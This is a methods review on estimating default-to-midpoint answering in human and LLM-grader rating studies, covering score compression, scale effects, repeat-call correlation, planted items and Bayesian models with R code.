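Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis (2026), in *Learning to Pay Attention*, tested detectors that need no labelled examples of carelessness. The most consistent was a Chow–Liu tree, which learns how the answer to each question depends on the answer to one related question, then flags people whose combination of answers is improbable. They compared its rankings with attention checks or similar evidence in nine survey datasets. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen inattentive person ranks as more suspicious than an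 attentive one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Some of the results were:

| Survey | People who failed the check | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | 6 of 308 | 0.88 |
| Political attitudes in California | 975 of 2,725 | 0.80 |
| COVID-19 headlines, strictest check | 636 of 853 | 0.53 |
| COVID-19 headlines, most lenient check | 68 of 853 | 0.67 |
| MTurk workers' finances, first check | 161 of 2,277 | 0.58 |
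| MTurk workers' finances, second check | 140 of 2,277 | 0.59 |

The 0.88 is based on only six people. The California result is more convincing, since all of the 100 most suspicious respondents had failed a check. The low values are partly due to the checks, which disagree with each other too much for a detector to match them closely. In the headline survey, 686 people failed at least one of four checks, but only 28 failed all four.

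Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis did not test MACE, spammer scores or mixture models, so their results can't rank those methods against the tree. The methods' assumptions do suggest how they would treat different workers:

| Method | Always answers 3 | Answers at random | Defaults to 3 on a fifth of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | Passes if most outputs get a 3 | Low score | Slightly lower score |
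| Spammer score | Zero | Zero | 64% of the honest score |
| MACE | θ near 0, ξ all on 3 | θ near 0, ξ spread evenly | θ a fifth lower |
| Chow–Liu tree | May look typical | Usually looks suspicious | May look typical |

The tree has trouble detecting habitual 3s because it flags improbable combinations of answers. If 3 is the most common answer to every question, a row of 3s can be among the most probable records in the data. The method also needs everyone to answer the same questions, whereas crowd workers usually rate different sets of outputs. To use it in a rating study, the researchers would have to give all workers a shared set with enough clearly good and clearly bad outputs to make a row of 3s improbable.

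## How model graders break the assumptions

Model graders have scoring habits too, but published tests have mostly found them away from the midpoint. Some graders avoid the ends of the scale, others give mostly high scores, and one used almost nothing but two scores. Adding extra probability at the midpoint, 3, doesn't capture any of these habits. Repeated scores from one model are also much less independent than scores from different people.

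### Avoiding the ends of the scale

The most detailed evidence of compression comes from a May 2026 study, *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, which used the Clock Drawing Test, a screening test for cognitive impairment. A patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a trained rater scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet a written scoring guide and 597 drawings from a long-running study of older Americans. The sample included 97 drawings that human raters had scored 0 and 100 for each score from 1 to 5. All four models ran at temperature zero, which makes a model pick its most probable answer. For comparison, the researchers trained vision models on other drawings from the same long-running study.

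GPT-5 did well by the usual measures, coming within one point of the human score on 92% of drawings, compared with 91% for the best vision model. But it scored 57 of the 97 true 0s as 1 and 60 of the 100 true 5s as 4. Overall, 34.0% of its scores erred toward the centre, against 25.6% for the vision model. Some errors toward the centre are unavoidable, because any wrong score for a true 0 or 5 must fall in that direction. The gap between the two models is therefore better evidence of compression than the 34.0% alone. Gemini and Claude showed the pattern more strongly, and GPT-5 repeated it on drawings from Thailand.

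The researchers then changed GPT-5's prompt in two ways:

| Prompt | Average error, in points | True 0s scored 0 | True 5s scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring guide only | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| Guide plus 30 scored drawings | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Guide without medical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The scored drawings, five for each score, reduced the compression but didn't remove it. They helped much more at the top of the scale than at the bottom, where GPT-5 still scored about 59% of the true 0s too high. Removing the medical terms tested whether GPT-5 avoided extreme scores because they sounded like diagnoses. That explanation looks wrong, since GPT-5 gave accurate drawings even fewer 5s after the terms were removed.

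The researchers conclude that GPT-5 can recognise extreme cases but tends not to give them extreme scores. Their data support this at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to 35% of the true 0s but only 2% of the true 1s. But at the top, it gave a 5 to 22% of the true 5s and 26% of the true 4s. If GPT-5 could tell the two apart but was reluctant to give a 5, it would still have given 5s to a larger share of the true 5s. With only the written guide, it probably couldn't distinguish a good clock drawing from an accurate one.

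The graded response model gives each grader a set of thresholds but only one sharpness. In these data, the log odds of scoring at least 1 rise by 3.3 between the true 0s and the true 1s, while the log odds of scoring 5 fall by 0.2 between the true 4s and the true 5s. A single sharpness can't fit both changes unless the true 4s and 5s are almost equal in quality. A many-facet Rasch model could represent the shortage of 0s only if each grader has its own thresholds. The version in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* can't represent it because it gives all AI graders the same thresholds.

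A midpoint spike would miss GPT-5's habit completely. A scale from 0 to 5 has six points and no midpoint, and the surplus scores were 1s and 4s. Suppose a grader had the same habit on a scale from 1 to 5, turning 60% of its 1s into 2s and 60% of its 5s into 4s:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest opinions, Beta(2, 2) | 10.4% | 24.8% | 29.6% | 24.8% | 10.4% |
| Grader that avoids the ends | 4.2% | 31.0% | 29.6% | 31.0% | 4.2% |
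| Beta(3, 3), near the best fit | 5.8% | 26.0% | 36.5% | 26.0% | 5.8% |

The grader gives fewer 3s than the fitted curve predicts, so the estimated default rate π would be zero. An exact fit would need a π of about −21%. The raters in the earlier Beta(5, 5) example also avoided the ends, but their scores clustered at 3. Compression can look like a spike or a dip at 3, depending on how far the grader moves its scores.

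### Favourite scores away from the midpoint

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a more extreme case. In June 2026, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues had three examiners and 26 model graders score the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions from 0 to 10 in half points (*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*). Haiku gave nine of the answers a 3.5 and the other six a 7.5. When it scored all 150 answers in the study, the only other scores it gave were a handful of 1.5s and 5.5s.

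These four numbers probably come from the official grading rules, which sort answers into bands. For example, an answer with the right conclusion and good reasoning gets 7 to 8, and one with the right conclusion but weaker reasoning can get 2 to 5. Each of Haiku's four scores is the centre of a band, so Haiku may have chosen a band and then given its midpoint. That would be a kind of midpoint habit, but the score still depended on the answer. An analyst would normally put the spike at 5, the midpoint of the whole scale, but Haiku gave none of the 15 answers a 5.

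Haiku's written reasons were coherent legal analyses, so Akarajaradwong and colleagues attribute the problem to its use of the scale. GPT-5.4 Mini, by contrast, gave high scores to answers with the right conclusion even when it commented that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete. Its average of 6.39 across the 150 answers was the highest of any grader. A discrete beta model would fit this leniency as a higher mean μ, as if the answers were better.

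Other graders give scores that cluster near the top of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to score solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10. Each problem had ten solutions, half of them wrong according to expert checks, yet the scores were heavily concentrated near 10. They suggest that overconfident scoring explains why one grader, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was good at getting correct solutions into its top five but worse at finer rankings. For this grader and the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 53% of the wrong solutions scored above the average for their problem.

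An analyst could move the spike to 10, since Taverne and Lambert's model allows a spike at any point. But many of the solutions deserved a 10, and the analyst can't tell how many from the scores alone. A beta curve with a high mean could also fit much of the crowding at 10 without any defaults. Here the expert checks resolve the ambiguity, because they found that only half of the solutions were correct.

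### The number, its position or its label

A grader might favour a score because of the number itself, its position on the scale, or how the grader interprets it. Grading the same outputs on a different scale can help separate these explanations.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models score the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They measured how consistent each model's scores were across the three scales, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The average was 0.96 for questions about moral choices but only 0.74 for open-ended chat answers, where Mistral 7B's was 0.48. Some of this inconsistency probably came from randomness rather than the change of scale, because the models ran at temperature 1 and their scores would have varied somewhat even if they had used the same scale twice.

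The researchers also compared the models with 12 graduate students on 150 items. Overall, agreement was highest on the 0 to 5 scale, at 0.853, and lowest on the 0 to 10 scale, at 0.805. For chat answers, though, the 0 to 10 scale gave the best agreement, so the results are too mixed to recommend one scale for everything.

In a November 2026 experiment, *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues changed the numbers more directly. They had GPT-5-mini answer 2,284 maths, science, coding, chat and instruction-following prompts, then score its own answers on 13 different ranges. They tried further ranges to find out why some produced very different results. To compare the ranges, they converted every score to a scale from 0 to 100.

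| Range | Most common score | Share of answers | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 78.9% | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |

On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini's most common score was 7.0. If only position mattered, it would have stayed at the top of the range. This pulled the converted scores down, and on average across the benchmarks, 81.5% of answers scored more than 10 points away from their result on an ordinary scale from 0 to 100. Moving the range to 6.0 to 7.0, which kept the same width but made 7 the top score, reduced this to 16.0%. This is strong evidence that GPT-5-mini favours certain numbers. These aren't always whole numbers, because its most common score between 3.7 and 4.7 was 4.6.

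Explaining what the top score means also helped. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to give the maximum score, 7.2, to a fully correct or excellent response, it gave that score to 95.4% of the answers on MATH-500, a maths benchmark, but only 24.2% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts. Such an explanation can probably override a model's tendency to give certain numbers more easily when the answer is plainly right or wrong.

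Kim and colleagues repeated part of the test with 16 other graders. They compared scores given on a range of 0 to 5 with scores given on a range of 0.74 to 1.48, and counted how many differed by more than 10 points after conversion to a common scale. The share was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models were usually more consistent, but Qwen3's 8B model was more consistent than its 32B model. The language of the instructions also affected scores. On the range of 0.74 to 1.48, GPT-5-mini gave the top score to 33.9% of English answers when the instructions were in English and to 14.3% when they were in Chinese.

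The most relevant evidence about the midpoint comes from *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026). The study had ten models rate how toxic or how positive sentences were, and compared their ratings with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people per sentence. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, which are newer than the graders in the other studies here, though stronger models have appeared since. The study used four scales, which ran from 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100.

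The scales from 1 to 7 and from −3 to 3 both have seven points, but the midpoint is 4 on the first and 0 on the second. On the scale from −3 to 3, the models rated toxicity too high by an average of 0.31 points (converted to the scale from 1 to 7). The researchers suggest that the models took 0 to mean "neutral". A harmless sentence should get −3, but a model that took 0 to mean "not toxic" would give it a 0, equivalent to a 4 out of 7. Moving only about one sentence in ten this way would raise the average by 0.31. These sentences would create a spike at the midpoint even though the model had correctly judged them harmless, and inflated discrete beta regression would probably count them as defaults.

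Prompts that explained the scale more fully reduced this error. Changing the scale had little effect for positive and negative sentiment, where a neutral midpoint makes sense.

Model graders can still be useful despite these problems. Across all the designs that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested, the models' averages differed from the human averages by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. Rankings can also stay similar when the scale changes. Son and colleagues rescored their maths solutions with two other prompts, one with a scale from 0 to 7 and one with a yes-or-no verdict. For the two models they tested, the rankings from different prompts had correlations above 0.9. An estimate of π is less robust than a ranking because it depends on how many scores equal one particular number.

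### Repeat calls are not new raters

Repeated scores of the same output from one model are easy to collect, but they add almost no information at temperature zero. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had three models score the 15 bar-exam answers three times each and measured agreement between the runs, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. So temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical scores from every model, but the small differences between runs can't replace independent opinions.

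Sampling at a higher temperature produces more variety, but repeated scores of the same item remain strongly correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (October 2025, revised 2026) measured this with 52,500 verdicts from seven open-weight models. Each model judged whether an answer agreed with a reference answer, ten times per item, at temperature 0.7. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt.

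If ρ is this correlation, N repeat verdicts are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The benefit of more calls runs out quickly:

| Correlation | 10 calls are worth | 100 calls are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.93 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Suppose a model grader accepts incorrect answers 20% of the time. If every verdict were independent, each incorrect answer would be accepted about twice in ten calls. In practice, the grader accepts some incorrect answers almost every time and others almost never. The paper's beta-binomial latent class model therefore gives each item its own chance of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution.

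Let θ be the share of answers that are correct, ε₀ the rate at which the grader accepts wrong answers, and ε₁ the rate at which it rejects correct ones. With s = (1 − ρ)/ρ, an item's chance of acceptance comes from

Beta(ε₀s, (1 − ε₀)s) if the answer is wrong

Beta((1 − ε₁)s, ε₁s) if the answer is correct

and the number of acceptances in N calls is then binomial. The two groups have weights 1 − θ and θ. With ε₀ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.7, the first curve is about Beta(0.09, 0.34), which has most of its probability near 0 and 1. Asking again about a wrong answer that the grader accepted will therefore usually produce the same mistake.

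An older version of the model ignored the correlation and treated verdicts as independent. It produced 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate in 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, and none contained the rate calculated from human labels. On the balanced dataset, the beta-binomial model's intervals contained the human-based values for that rate and for the share of correct answers 90% of the time. This model needs at least five verdicts per item to estimate ρ along with the error rates, and no number of verdicts is enough if ρ is 1.

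These were yes-or-no verdicts, so the correlations may differ for scores from 1 to 5. But the same formula shows how much treating repeat calls as independent could overstate the precision of an estimate of π. Suppose a grader scores 100 outputs ten times each, and a quarter of the 1,000 scores are 3s. Assuming independence gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points for that share. With a correlation of 0.7, the correct standard error is 3.7 points, because the scores carry only as much information as about 137 independent ones. π is harder to estimate than the share of 3s, so its uncertainty would be larger still.

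Repeat calls help measure a grader's own average. Son and colleagues scored each maths solution 64 times and found that the average of eight calls was close to the average of all 64. But even with 64 calls, GPT-OSS-120B ranked a correct solution above a wrong one only 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

Using different models adds more information. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged three models, the models' errors partly cancelled out, and the deviation from human ratings fell by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. Averaging three graders with independent errors of equal size would reduce it by about 42%.

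Different models can still all miss a view that a human grader holds. On three bar-exam answers that reached the right conclusion without citing a key section of the law, one examiner gave scores of 1 or 2 and the other two gave 6 to 8. Of the 26 models, 22 gave these answers an average score of 5 or more, and none consistently graded like the stricter examiner. Adding more models from different companies would not have revealed the strict view, though with only three examiners, it's unclear how common that view is among people.

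### What carelessness could mean for a model

The usual definition of careless responding doesn't fit a model grader, because a model doesn't get bored or tired. Each call normally starts afresh, so the model treats the thousandth output the same as the first unless the researchers put several outputs in one prompt. Time spent working could help explain why crowd workers default to the middle option, but it would be of little use as a predictor for a model. A change in the model or prompt partway through a study would matter more.

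For a model, a more useful definition of a careless score is one that doesn't change when the quality of the output does. By this definition, a 10 for a wrong proof is suspicious if the grader also gives 10s to correct proofs. GPT-5's 4s for clock drawings also partly fit, since accurate drawings and slightly flawed ones usually got the same score. Haiku's 3.5s and 7.5s are crude but not careless in this sense, because it gave different scores to different answers.

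Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, is the closest thing to attention that researchers can adjust. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models check 600 answers to difficult questions against reference answers, at low and medium effort. Lower effort changed accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points on average, but 13.5% of verdicts on 47 ambiguous answers changed. These results may not apply to scoring a summary from 1 to 5, because the graders were given the correct answers and the researchers based most of their labels on agreement among the graders.

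A model can also have a specific reason for giving a score near the middle. On one of the disputed bar-exam answers, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5 out of 10. All three wrote that the answer left out the key section of the law, and they placed it in the band for acceptable reasoning. A written explanation doesn't prove what produced the score, as GPT-5.4 Mini's comments showed. Still, these look like considered judgements, and a large batch of similar answers could produce a surplus of middling scores even if no grader chose the middle by default.

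### Reading the probabilities behind a score

For some models, analysts can read the distribution of possible scores directly, whereas for people they have to infer it from the scores given. A language model generates text one token (a short piece of text, such as a word or a digit) at a time. Before choosing each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt asks for a single digit from 1 to 5, the probabilities of those five tokens show how likely the model was to give each score.

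The score that the model reports depends on the temperature as well as on these probabilities. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a grader's original probabilities for an average output match the Beta(2, 2) shares:

| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 24.8% | 29.6% | 24.8% | 10.4% |
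| 0.5 | 4.7% | 26.5% | 37.7% | 26.5% | 4.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 12.7% | 74.6% | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature zero, the grader would give every such output a 3, even though it assigned 70% of its probability to other scores. An analyst who saw 1,000 of these scores, all at the midpoint, might take them for an extreme case of default answering, when the temperature setting had created the pattern. Many evaluations use temperature zero to make their results repeatable, so anyone estimating π from a model's scores should check this setting first.

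The original probabilities also put an upper limit on the default rate, π. Every default answer is a 3, so π can't be larger than the probability of a 3. If a grader gives an excellent output a 2% chance of scoring 3, its default rate for that output is at most 2%. If π is the same for every output, that limit applies to all of them, so one clearly excellent or terrible output can rule out a large default rate without fitting a beta curve.

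The full set of probabilities can also reveal disagreement that an average would hide. Kher and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B sometimes split most of its probability between the two ends of a five-point scale. If it gave 1 and 5 a 50% chance each, its average score would be 3, even though it would never choose 3. An analyst who rounded such averages before fitting a midpoint spike would count them as midpoint ratings.

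Not every provider makes these probabilities available. Even when they are available, a score of 7.5 or 10 may take more than one token, so the analyst has to multiply the token probabilities. A bigger problem arises when the model reasons before giving a score. Once it has written "this is a solid but flawed answer, so it deserves a 3", the probability of the token "3" may be close to 100%, even if a different line of reasoning might have led to another score. To estimate the full distribution, the analyst would have to sample many lines of reasoning and average the score probabilities that follow them.

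## Designing a rating study that can estimate the default rate

A single histogram fits many values of π, so most of the evidence about defaults has to come from how researchers collect the ratings. Suppose 200 crowd workers each score 30 outputs from 1 to 5. A workable mix would be:

| What to collect | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outputs | 24 per worker, eight workers per output | Separates an output's quality from its raters' habits |
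| Clearly good outputs | 2 per worker | Attentive raters seldom give these a 3 |
| Clearly bad outputs | 2 per worker | Shows whether raters replace harsh scores with 3s |
| Repeated outputs | 2 per worker | Separates random defaults from softened scores |
| "Cannot judge" button | A random half of the workers | Shows how many 3s workers will give up |
| Time taken | Every rating | Helps to identify defaults on ordinary outputs |

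### Choosing what raters see

The clearly good and clearly bad outputs are planted items, whose quality the researchers already know. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that such items need near-certain answers and should look like the rest of the task. They tested this with 90 Prolific annotators who chose between AI responses. Some planted questions contained an instruction, such as "Please select the first option", and others were ordinary comparisons with an obvious winner. Both kinds separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones, but the ordinary comparisons did so better. The experiment was small, but the result is plausible because a rater can spot an instruction while skimming.

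To find candidates, they used a reward model, which predicts which of two responses people will prefer. In most of the six datasets they tried, its most confident predictions matched people's choices over 90% of the time. In a rating study, experts should still check each candidate, since the better of two responses may deserve only a 3.

Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred planted questions, which suits a client who wants to assess and pay each worker individually. If there are many workers, two good planted questions per worker are enough to estimate an average default rate. The researchers should draw these questions from a larger pool so that workers don't learn to recognise them.

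If eight workers score each ordinary output, the same budget covers fewer outputs. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that fewer items with more ratings each can make comparisons between two models more reproducible.

Each worker should also rate outputs from every system. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, but all four scored every submission, so their differences in harshness cancelled out when the submissions were compared. Default answers would still shrink the gaps between systems.

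The repeated outputs should be good ones, spaced far enough apart that workers forget their first score. Suppose honest opinions follow Beta(3, 1) and don't change between the two ratings. If workers default to 3 on a random quarter of ratings, about 73 of 200 pairs of ratings will start with a 5, and about 18 of those will go from 5 to 3. If workers instead lower a random quarter of their 5s to 4s, about 18 pairs will go from 5 to 4. Workers who always click 3 will produce neither change.

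The researchers should assign the "cannot judge" button by worker, not by output, because workers who have seen it may use 3 differently afterwards. Suppose 47% of ratings are 3s without the button, while with it 39% are 3s, 8% are "cannot judge", and the other scores don't change. Then about 8% of ratings without the button are 3s from workers who couldn't judge the output and would say so if they had the button. With 2,400 ratings of ordinary outputs in each half, the margin of error on that estimate is about three percentage points, or more if ratings cluster by worker. The full share of 3s from workers who couldn't judge is probably higher, since few of the British respondents stopped choosing "neither/nor" when the card offered "don't know".

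The software can record copying as well as times. Aquilina and colleagues told participants not to use AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied a post's text.

### Changing the scale for model graders

For model graders, researchers can vary the order, numbers and labels of the scores in the prompt. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) listed the descriptions of the scores 1 to 5 in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A grader with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time.

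If the five scores are listed in their usual order, a habit of choosing the third line would look like a default to 3. If that habit produces 10% of all ratings, rotating the list spreads them evenly, so each score receives 2% and the spike at 3 disappears. If the extra ratings stay with the description of a middling output wherever it appears in the list, position isn't the cause.

Researchers can get most of the improvement in agreement with human ratings from fewer than ten orders. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of the improvement from ten, and averaging over five gave 87%. Repeating one fixed order ten times gave only 8%.

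In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) changed the score labels to letter grades or Roman numerals. Letter grades changed 18–37% of individual scores, depending on the grader and dataset, and Roman numerals changed 16–52%. The overall distribution changed little for most graders, so π may be more stable than individual scores. Li, Dou and colleagues advise against random orders, which tended to lower accuracy, but they didn't average over several orders as Xu and colleagues did.

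They also found that some graders copied the score attached to an example answer when that score was between 1 and 4. A prompt with a single example scored 3 could create a spike at the midpoint. Examples at both ends of the scale are safer, and they reduced position bias in Xu and colleagues' tests. Renumbering the scale, for example from 1–5 to 0–4, is also useful because a grader that favours the digit 3 would then give too many second-highest scores instead of too many middle ones.

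### Estimating the rate from planted items

Suppose the 100 workers without the extra button give 200 ratings to clearly good outputs, and 30% are 3s. Attentive raters would give these outputs a 3 only 6.7% of the time. Then

π = (0.30 − 0.067) / (1 − 0.067) = 0.25

The standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) / 0.933, or 0.035, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.18 to 0.32.

This calculation requires a source for the 6.7% but no beta curve. One option is to supervise a separate group of workers from the same platform and have them explain each score. Experts are less suitable because they may use the scale differently.

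The formula is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen correction, which estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders that mark answers right or wrong. Here the "test" is whether a rating is a 3. It catches every default, and its false alarm rate s is 6.7%. Their interval also allows for error in that rate. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, it uses

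variance of π = [x(1 − x)/n + (1 − π)² × s(1 − s)/m] / (1 − s)²

where x is the observed share of 3s, n is the number of planted ratings and m is the number of supervised ratings.

| Assumption about the 200 ratings | Estimate of π | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with the 6.7% known exactly | 0.25 | 0.18 to 0.32 |
| Independent, with the 6.7% estimated from 150 supervised ratings | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.33 |
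| Independent, but attentive raters would really give 10% 3s | 0.22 | 0.15 to 0.29 |
| A quarter of workers always click 3; 100 workers, 2 ratings each | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| A quarter of workers always click 3; 20 workers, 10 ratings each | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 |

Collecting more ratings won't correct an error in the 6.7% figure. If the supervised workers default on 5% of outputs, they will give 3s to 11.4% of them, and the estimate of π will fall to 0.21. Anyone who takes the figure from another study is assuming that its raters and outputs were similar. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the test separates the two groups poorly. If attentive raters gave 3s to the planted outputs 80% of the time, 200 ratings would produce an interval of about 0 to 0.50.

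The last two rows show why it is better to spread planted items over many workers. To get an interval that accounts for clustered ratings, an analyst can use a cluster bootstrap, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did for reviews of scientific papers. In each round, the analyst draws workers at random with replacement, keeping all of each worker's ratings together, redraws the 6.7% from the supervised ratings, and recalculates π. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the π values form the interval.

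If raters default less on easy outputs, the planted items will give too low a default rate for ordinary ones. Response times can help correct this. Of the 60 planted ratings that are 3s in the main example, about 50 are defaults and 10 are honest. Suppose 31 of the 60 are very fast, and 10% of honest ratings are very fast. Then about 1 of the 10 honest ratings is fast, which leaves about 30 of the 50 defaults, or 60%. An analyst can use this percentage, instead of a guess, to estimate defaults on ordinary outputs from the fast answers. This works even if default rates differ between easy and ordinary outputs, provided defaults are equally likely to be fast on both.

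### Fitting the models in order

The planted ratings should go into the same models as the ordinary ones, with their own average quality. A sensible order is:

1. Fit a discrete beta model without a spike, with effects for the system and offsets for each rater's harshness and spread. This shows how much graded opinion alone can explain.
2. Add one spike at 3, first with the same π everywhere and then with a separate π for each system.
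3. Replace the equal slices with free cut points, without a spike and then with one. If the spike disappears, the extra 3s may come from a wide middle band.
4. Give each rater a personal default rate, using the worker-level formula. This shows whether a few workers produce most of the defaults.

The analyst should compare the models by the probability they assign to ratings left out of the fitting, leaving out whole raters in one test and whole outputs in another. Leaving out single ratings is too easy a test, because the model has already been fitted to the same rater's other scores. Suppose clearly bad outputs receive 3s as often as clearly good ones. If a quarter of new raters always click 3, about 25% of new raters will give a 3 to all four planted outputs, whereas a model in which every rater defaults on a random quarter of outputs predicts less than 1%.

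Next, the analyst simulates ratings from each fitted model. Taverne and Lambert randomly draw whether each score comes from the spike or the curve. They use a different set of coefficients from the posterior each time, so the simulated scores reflect the uncertainty in the fit.

The most important counts to check are those at the ends of the scale, because a curve without a spike can match a high midpoint count only by narrowing, which lowers the counts it predicts at the ends. For the 1,000 invented ratings, the best curve without a spike predicts about 123 scores of 1 or 5, give or take 10, but the data contain 156. For the 200 planted ratings, a model with only a midpoint spike predicts less than one score of 1 or 2. If there are 15, some workers are probably clicking at random.

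### Skewed Score and software for the spike

Dubois and colleagues provide a framework for much of this in *Skewed Score*. They use a Bayesian ordered logit in which a score's expected position on the hidden scale is a sum of effects:

η = β₀ + grader effect + system effect + grader–system effect + item effect

The grader effect measures harshness. The grader–system effect can show whether a model grader favours outputs from its own family. In one version, the effects for human and model graders come from separate distributions, so the estimate for a grader with few scores also uses information from other graders of the same type. The analyst fits statistical models with and without a given effect, compares their predictions and then checks the size of the effect.

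All the examples use simulated scores, so they don't show how well the method works on real graders. The framework also has no term for default answers, so the analyst would have to add a spike at the middle option.

They removed each grader's harshness from the fitted model in an example where graders seemed to disagree badly, then simulated new scores, and agreement rose substantially. An analyst could use the same technique with a fitted spiked model, setting π to zero and simulating the scores that raters would have given without defaults.

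Dubois and colleagues supply their models in an open-source package, HiBayES, but a spike needs custom code. Stan and PyMC, two general tools for Bayesian models, can fit it, and so can brms, an R package that lets users define their own distributions for Stan. For one group of ratings without predictors, a few lines of ordinary R are enough:

```r
counts <- c(78, 186, 472, 186, 78)
nll <- function(par) {
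  mu <- plogis(par[1]); phi <- plogis(par[2]); d <- plogis(par[3])
  k <- 1/phi - 1
  prob <- (1 - d) * diff(pbeta((0:5)/5, mu * k, (1 - mu) * k))
  prob[3] <- prob[3] + d
  -sum(counts * log(prob))
}
plogis(optim(c(0, -1, -1), nll)$par)
```

The result is about 0.50 for μ, 0.20 for φ and 0.25 for π.

### How many ratings to collect

A power analysis estimates how often a planned study would detect a difference of a given size. Howcroft and Rieser used simulations to do this for human ratings and released their code. They fitted ordered probit models to existing datasets to estimate how much raters and texts vary and how far apart the cut points are. They then chose a difference between two systems, simulated 100 experiments for each design, and counted how many detected it. Each simulated participant saw 25 items, and never the same item from both systems.

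Nine of the 12 real differences they estimated were below 0.46 on the hidden scale. With 100 items and three ratings per text, detecting a difference of 0.46 with 80% power generally required an ordinal model. They also recommend clear instructions and training, which reduce the noise in ratings.

To plan a study of defaults, researchers can simulate from the spiked model and record how wide the interval for π is and how often it contains the true value. They should also simulate raters who never default but soften their scores, to see how often the method finds defaults that don't exist.

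By a rough calculation, estimating a π of 25% to within five percentage points takes about 370 independent ratings of clearly good outputs. If two ratings by the same worker have a correlation of 0.3, it takes about 480 ratings at two per worker, or 1,370 at ten per worker. The first design needs about 240 workers and the second about 137, so which is cheaper depends on the cost of recruiting.

The starting values should come from a pilot with real raters rather than AI-simulated ones. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), the effects from one type of AI-simulated participant implied that studies needed 3 to 20 people per condition, but the effects in real people implied 21 to 145.

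If the purpose is to rank systems, researchers can count how often the simulated studies recover the right order. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) did this for 24 systems and estimated a success rate of 87% with 60 blocks of 30 comparisons and 92% with 80 blocks.

### Reporting the rate and the rankings

The researchers should report π with its interval and the model that produced it. For the running example, they could write that planted items gave a default rate of 25% (18–32%), a beta curve with a spike gave 25%, and a normal curve with equal bands gave 21%. They should add that with free cut points and no planted items, the ratings were consistent with any default rate from 0 to 47%.

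They shouldn't delete the 3s. Besides discarding real judgements (47% of the 3s in this example), this would distort the averages. For a system with Beta(3, 1) opinions, the average would rise from its true value of 4.2 to 4.4. A better correction for a system's average is

3 + (observed average − 3) / (1 − π)

Rankings should appear under every model. Take the earlier pair of systems, where raters default on half of system A's long answers but only 10% of system B's. Suppose a model with one shared rate estimates it at 30%, and the models with separate rates recover the true values:

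| Model | System A | System B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spike | 3.50 | 3.54 | B |
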